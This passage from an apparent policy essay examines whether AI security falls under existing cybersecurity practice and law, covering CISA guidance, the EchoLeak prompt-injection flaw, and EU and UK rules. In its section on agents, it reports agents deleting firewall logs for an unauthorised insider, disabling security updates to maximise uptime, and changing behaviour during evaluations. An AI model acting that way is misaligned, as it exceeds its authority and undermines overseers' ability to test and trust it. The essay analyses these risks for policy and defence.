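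Their examples also deal more with finding flaws than with repairing them. An engineer who finds a race condition can change the lines of code that cause it. Musser and colleagues explain that a model has no comparable lines to change because its flaws come from the interaction of training data and training method. Developers therefore often can't foresee these flaws before training is complete. A repair may require expensive retraining, which can make the model worse at its normal work, or may not be possible at all. If customers have each adapted their own copy of the model, a repair to one may not carry over to the others.

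It can even be unclear whether there is a flaw to fix. Someone wearing sunglasses may defeat a facial recognition system without meaning to, and an attacker might wear the same sunglasses on purpose.

Musser and colleagues also note that most machine-learning libraries prepare images for a model with functions that attackers can exploit, even though safer functions are readily available. Making the safer functions the default would be a straightforward use of CISA's secure-by-default principle. A maker of ordinary software can often correct a bad default in the next update. But a model trained on images prepared one way doesn't easily handle images prepared another way, so switching functions later may require substantial retraining.

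EchoLeak took five months to fix. Adir Gruss, Aim's cofounder, told Goldman that this was very slow for such a flaw. He said Microsoft tried to fix it in April, then found further problems in May. He attributed part of the delay to the flaw's novelty, since Aim had to find the right teams at Microsoft and explain the problem to them. Incomplete patches are also common in ordinary software, so the delay alone is weak evidence that AI flaws are different. But Microsoft's fix closed one route of attack through one product. Gruss thinks the underlying weakness is that agents process trusted and untrusted text together, and that fixing it will require redesigning agents or putting much stricter controls around them. Aim sells such controls, but David C, who has no product to sell, reached much the same diagnosis.

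Despite these differences, Musser and colleagues did not want a separate system for AI flaws. The workshop's participants thought that existing processes for numbering, scoring and disclosing vulnerabilities were probably broad enough to cover many AI flaws. They expected organisations to mitigate flaws more often than fix them, and to keep running some systems with known flaws. They also warned against handing AI to existing security teams without more training and resources. This is a more careful version of CISA's view than the August 2023 essay, and it has held up better. For example, Microsoft could report and number EchoLeak through the ordinary channels even though it had trouble fixing it.

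### Agents that follow improper requests

CISA extended its view to agents in May 2026, in guidance written with the NSA and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* calls AI systems "fundamentally IT systems" because they run on software and hardware and operate over networks. It recommends that organisations manage AI security within their existing frameworks instead of treating it as a standalone discipline. CISA (2026) listed this recommendation first when it announced the guidance. An appendix lists what organisations should have in place before they adopt any agent. Most of these measures, such as strong authentication and tested incident response plans, would suit any computer system.

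But the six agencies also find agents harder to secure than traditional systems, and say that organisations should use them only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". They say this is partly because an error in one component can spread to others, agents may respond differently to identical prompts, and some agents change their behaviour during evaluations. They add that the limits of current tests can make it "nearly impossible" to validate an agent's security reliably. This is hard to reconcile with Spring and Bawa's confidence, eighteen months earlier, that established testing methods needed only some adaptation.

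One scenario in the guidance involves an agent that installs security patches and that the company allows to write almost anywhere in the file system. A malicious insider asks it to patch every machine and also clean up the firewall logs, which could contain evidence of an intrusion. The agent does both, although the insider is not in the IT group authorized to order such work.

Long-standing security practices would have saved the logs. Under least privilege, the agent could write only where patches go, so it could not delete logs for anyone. If the system checked each requester's authority, it would prevent the confused deputy problem, because the insider could not use the agent's permissions. The agencies also want systems to hold any request to delete logs until a person approves it. None of these measures relies on the agent's judgement.

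But they don't make that judgement any better. Suppose the insider does belong to the IT group, and asks the agent to return one server to an earlier version of a program, saying that the new version keeps crashing. The earlier version has a known flaw that the insider plans to exploit. Updates sometimes break things, so a patching agent may well need the power to reverse them, and least privilege would leave that power in place. An experienced administrator might ask to see evidence of the crashes, but the agent may comply without asking.

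Conventional software can't recognise an improper request either, which supports CISA's view. A script will delete whatever its user tells it to, and companies have controlled scripts for decades with permissions and approvals. But a script can do only the few things its author wrote into it, so a security team can review them one by one. People use agents because agents accept open-ended requests in plain language, and no team can review every request in advance. Designers can require human approval for the dangerous actions they foresee, but this restores some of the labour the agent was supposed to save. The agencies also suggest using a second agent to check tasks against policy, but if it runs on a language model too, an attacker may be able to manipulate both.

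Agents can also cause problems without an attacker. In the guidance's example, an agent tasked with maximising a system's uptime disables security updates because they require restarts. Removing the agent's control over updates would prevent this particular failure, but only if someone had anticipated it.

The agencies' restriction to low-risk tasks addresses failures that nobody has anticipated. It is consistent with their claim that AI systems are IT systems, because an ordinary risk assessment can conclude that a tool is unfit for a job. David C makes a similar point about language models whose remaining risk a system cannot tolerate. But the restriction leaves customers to judge which tasks are safe enough for a product whose security even its maker may be unable to validate. Some customers probably already use agents for riskier tasks than the agencies would like, since the guidance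 opens by noting that agents already support "mission-critical capabilities" in critical infrastructure and defence.

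## Whether existing practice amounts to existing law

In their May 2026 guidance on agents, CISA and its partners told organisations to manage AI security within their existing frameworks. They were advising people who run computer systems, but a company that opposed new regulation could quote the advice to a legislator as a reason to leave the law alone. "Existing security practice governs AI" can mean at least three things:

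- Existing security practices apply to AI systems.
- Existing cybersecurity law already covers AI systems.
- AI systems need no security law of their own.

Someone can accept the claim about practice but reject both claims about law. Regular backups suit nearly every business, but that doesn't mean the law requires them. A law can also cover AI inadequately. For example, a rule requiring users to install security updates promptly applies to an AI product like any other, but it doesn't address a flaw that has no update.

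### What CISA has claimed

CISA holds that existing practices apply to AI, but Lai and Spring took no side on the law in their 2023 essay. They noted that executives, policymakers and academics were debating guardrails for the most powerful systems, and said AI must be secure by design "whatever the outcome of these conversations". They also called secure-by-design practices "a foundation on which other guardrails and safety principles depend", which implies that there will be other guardrails.

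CISA's later texts (the joint guidelines of November 2023, the Roadmap, the 2025 data sheet and the guidance on agents) also do not claim that existing law covers AI or that AI needs no law of its own. CISA presented the joint guidelines as a complement to the voluntary commitments that AI companies had made to the White House.

Jen Easterly, CISA's director until January 2025, wanted new law for software in general. In a speech at Carnegie Mellon University in February 2023, she suggested legislation that would stop software makers from disclaiming liability in their contracts and give some legal protection to companies that develop their products securely. If AI is software, it has the same liability gap that Easterly wanted to close. But McKay (2026), in *Who's Going to Protect America's Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?*, recalls that she often said the agency had no intention of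 becoming a regulator.

The Trump administration comes closer to the view that AI needs no security law of its own. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). But a government could prefer cooperation to regulation whether or not it thought AI was software.

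### Whom CISA can bind

The joint guidance is voluntary. CISA can issue binding operational directives, which are compulsory cybersecurity orders, but only to federal civilian agencies. The directives don't apply to the armed forces, the intelligence agencies' own systems or private companies.

CISA's directives already cover some AI products without a new AI law. When CISA added the first Langflow flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities in May 2025, civilian agencies that used Langflow had three weeks to deal with it. But the order applied only to Langflow's users, whereas Secure by Design would shift the burden from users to makers. The order also worked only because the flaw had a CVE identifier and a fix that users could install. A general weakness to prompt injection may have neither.

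CISA will soon have some power over private companies too. Geller (2026) reported in *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies* that the agency was finalising an incident-reporting regulation under a 2022 law. Critical infrastructure companies will have to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. The law isn't limited to particular kinds of software, so it should cover at least some attacks on AI systems, though reporting an attack is a much smaller duty than preventing one.

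Other federal law covers AI unevenly. Since 2023, makers of internet-connected medical devices have had to give the Food and Drug Administration an SBOM and a plan for handling security flaws when they apply to sell a new device. The requirement covers AI software that reads X-rays, if it counts as a device and can connect to the internet. The maker of a customer service chatbot has no equivalent duty, even if the chatbot uses the same kind of model. Most of these gaps already existed for ordinary software.

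### Turning practice into a contract term

A government can also make a practice compulsory by refusing to buy from companies that don't follow it. CISA came close to doing this for AI in 2024.

Under President Biden's 2021 order on cybersecurity, companies that sold software to federal agencies had to sign a form stating that they followed certain secure development practices from a National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) framework. NIST was preparing additions to the framework for generative AI. At a NIST workshop in January 2024, Jonathan Spring, who co-wrote the 2023 essay, argued that the form should include these additions. His slides, *CISA Presentation for NIST Secure Software Development Workshop for Generative AI* (Spring and Stanley 2024), put the form under the heading "Generative AI is Software".

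This is probably the closest a CISA official has come to saying that existing rules cover AI. Spring's reasoning implies that the form already applied to AI suppliers, since they sell software, but didn't yet require enough of them. That was a fair reading, because the form covered matters such as secure build environments and the origins of code, and a company could sign it truthfully without knowing where its training data came from.

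CISA released the final form in March 2024, before NIST finished its AI additions in July. In January 2025 President Biden ordered a stricter system, in which suppliers would send CISA evidence to support their statements, but Trump cancelled that part of the order in June. In January 2026 the White House budget office withdrew the instruction that had made the form compulsory across government. Each agency now decides whether to ask suppliers to sign it.

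In the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, Congress told the Defense Department to write a security framework for the AI it buys and to put the requirements into its contracting rules. The framework has to address risks specific to AI, such as data poisoning, but must draw on existing cybersecurity documents as far as feasible. This approach is similar to CISA's, but it carries a legal obligation. The obligation applies only to companies that want defence contracts, though those contracts may be worth a good deal to a large AI company.

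### Two European laws and a British code

The European Union has passed both kinds of law, one for AI and one for digital products in general.

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. Providers must guard, where appropriate, against attacks including data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components and inputs designed to make a model err. A tool that scores job applicants counts as high-risk, so the maker of the CV-screening tool in David C's example would have to consider hidden instructions in a CV. The maker can be required to explain what it did about that risk, even though the law can't remove it.

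The Act would also give the vendor of the hospital's triage tool more power over its model supplier than the 2023 guidelines did. Emergency triage tools are on the high-risk list too, and the Act requires the vendor and supplier to agree in writing on the information and technical access the vendor needs to comply.

These duties do not apply to high-risk systems yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the technical standards explaining how to meet them were late. The EU agreed in 2026 to postpone the duties until December 2027 for systems such as hiring tools, and until August 2028 for AI built into products that have their own safety laws.

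The Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software in general. Much of it resembles Secure by Design, but it carries fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Manufacturers must ship products in a secure default configuration, draw up an SBOM and provide free security updates, normally for at least five years. Since September 2026 they have had to report flaws that attackers are exploiting, and the other main duties begin in December 2027.

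If a high-risk AI product falls under both the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act, its maker can satisfy the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements (Article 15) by meeting those of the Cyber Resilience Act and documenting the protection that Article 15 calls for. So the EU treats AI products as software with some additional problems, much as Lai and Spring did, but makes securing them a legal duty. The Cyber Resilience Act mostly leaves out services that run entirely online, though, and many people use large models through such services.

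Britain has a separate, voluntary code for AI. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published its AI cyber security code of practice in January 2025, with thirteen principles that build on the joint guidelines of 2023. The European standards body ETSI turned the code into a technical specification that April and then into a full European standard, EN 304 223, which it announced in January 2026. The standard is also voluntary, but a buyer can write it into a contract more easily than a loosely worded guideline. Britain also published a voluntary code for software in general in May 2025.

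### Whether AI needs rules of its own

The British department says AI needs a separate code because it differs from other software in its exposure to data poisoning and indirect prompt injection, in how hard it is to see inside a model, and in how developers manage data. Lai and Spring conceded the point about data but wanted only additions to existing practice.

The Cyber Resilience Act shows why additions may be necessary. Subject to a risk assessment, it requires products to reach the market without known exploitable vulnerabilities. This is demanding but reasonable for most software, but every current language model is known to be vulnerable to prompt injection. A strict regulator could conclude that products built on these models can't be sold, while a lenient one could decide that prompt injection isn't a vulnerability in the legal sense. Neither interpretation would help a maker decide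 how tightly to restrict a model's tools. A rule written for AI could require, for instance, that a model reading a stranger's email be unable to open confidential files.

Frank Easterbrook, a US appeals court judge, made the classic argument for general rules in *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse* (1996). He argued that a special law of cyberspace made no more sense than a special law of horses. Courts hear cases about horse sales and people kicked by horses, but the way to understand them is to study the law of contracts and injuries. Easterbrook also warned that lawmakers who write special rules for a technology they barely understand will probably write bad ones.

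This applies fairly well to AI security. A bank that replaces a hand-written fraud filter with a trained model still has the same duty to protect its customers' money. If its legal duties changed with the method, its lawyers would spend their time on whether the filter counts as AI. The AI Act's postponement is some evidence for Easterbrook's warning, since the Act's standards were late while the Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duty began on time. The evidence isn't conclusive, because standards bodies had to settle much more than security for the AI Act.

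Where American policymakers have asked for anything, they have mostly followed Easterbrook's approach. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, as quoted in Raunak and Cihon's *AI Incident Response* (2026), called for adding AI to "existing incident response doctrine". Johnson's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (2026) described a proposal to give AI the same status as sectors such as energy and water, with CISA as the lead agency. The designation would give AI companies access to federal services and resources, but wouldn't by itself require them to secure their products.

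Treating AI as software brings it under existing law only where there are general rules for software. In the EU, a regulator that treats AI as software can apply the Cyber Resilience Act to it. The US has no comparable law, so treating AI as software there mostly leaves AI developers as free as other software makers. Easterly's liability proposal would have changed that without mentioning AI.

### CISA's position in late 2026

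CISA can't give orders to companies, so it has to persuade and help them, and it now has fewer people to do either. It lost about a third of its staff through cuts and departures during the first year of Trump's second term (Smalley, 2026, *CISA head says agency must change quickly*). In June 2026 Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, described it as about half-staffed and promised to refill some 600 jobs. By late November around 400 candidates were going through hiring or security clearance, and the agency planned to hire at least 600 more people (Sabin, 2026, *Trump's cyber leadership shake-up comes at a critical moment*).

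The White House's fiscal 2027 budget proposal, however, would give CISA about $2.49 billion, $386 million less than in 2025. In August the agency stopped offering six kinds of free security assessment to critical infrastructure operators, calling them redundant. James Lewis, a researcher at the Center for European Policy Analysis, told McKay that many water utilities have about a dozen employees, one of whom does cybersecurity in their spare time. Secure by Design was meant to ease the burden on customers like these, who are also the least able to judge which tasks are safe to give an AI agent.

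CISA has also lost influence in Washington. Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead the Super Intelligence Force, the White House's new AI task force. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists critical infrastructure providers among the groups the task force will consult, and coordinating with those providers is CISA's job. Yet Geller found that CISA was missing from public discussion of the task force. Clayton has since become acting national cyber director as well. CISA still has an acting director, Nick Andersen, and senators from both parties oppose the nominee to replace him, Michael LoSapio of the data company Palantir.

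Secure by Design has had a lower profile since its leaders resigned. The "drive security at scale" pillar, one of three in CISA's 2023 strategic plan, included the campaign's aim of getting manufacturers to build safer products. The pillars of its October 2026 strategy are "defend, harden, prevail". *CISA publishes strategy with eye on the next four years* (Starks, 2026) lists guidance on software security as one objective under "defend", next to work on emerging technologies, so the subject remains as a task within national defence. An internal memo that Andersen sent in November is slightly more encouraging. *CISA sets operational priorities for partnerships, risk assessments and systemic action* (Geller, 2026) reports that the memo includes reducing systemic vulnerabilities among the agency's goals.

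CISA's view of practice has changed less than its circumstances have. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), issued in October, offers AI developers voluntary practices for incidents involving AI agents. It builds on existing cybersecurity practice but acknowledges that agents raise some new problems. The document calls AI "super intelligence" (SI) because a September executive order made that the federal government's preferred term (Compton 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*).

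CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert issued on 30 November, is about attackers who use AI, so it isn't direct evidence on how to secure AI systems. It describes tools that use AI agents to automate stages of a break-in. CISA had responded to numerous incidents involving these tools at federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure organisations. The agency says the tools have changed the speed and scale of attacks, but not the techniques attackers use or the flaws they exploit.

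Most of CISA's advice is familiar: take systems off the public internet where possible, patch the riskiest flaws first, use strong authentication and apply least privilege. For patching, CISA refers every organisation to a directive that binds only civilian agencies, so for other organisations it is only a recommendation. To deal with faster attacks, CISA also advises defenders to watch for sudden bursts of activity, and to approve and test containment measures in advance so that staff needn't seek permission during an attack.

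All of this work in the alert is for the organisations under attack, and none of it is for the companies whose software contains the flaws. That is normal for an emergency notice, since a hospital can't wait for its suppliers to redesign their products, but it leaves customers with the work that CISA set out in 2023 to shift away from them.
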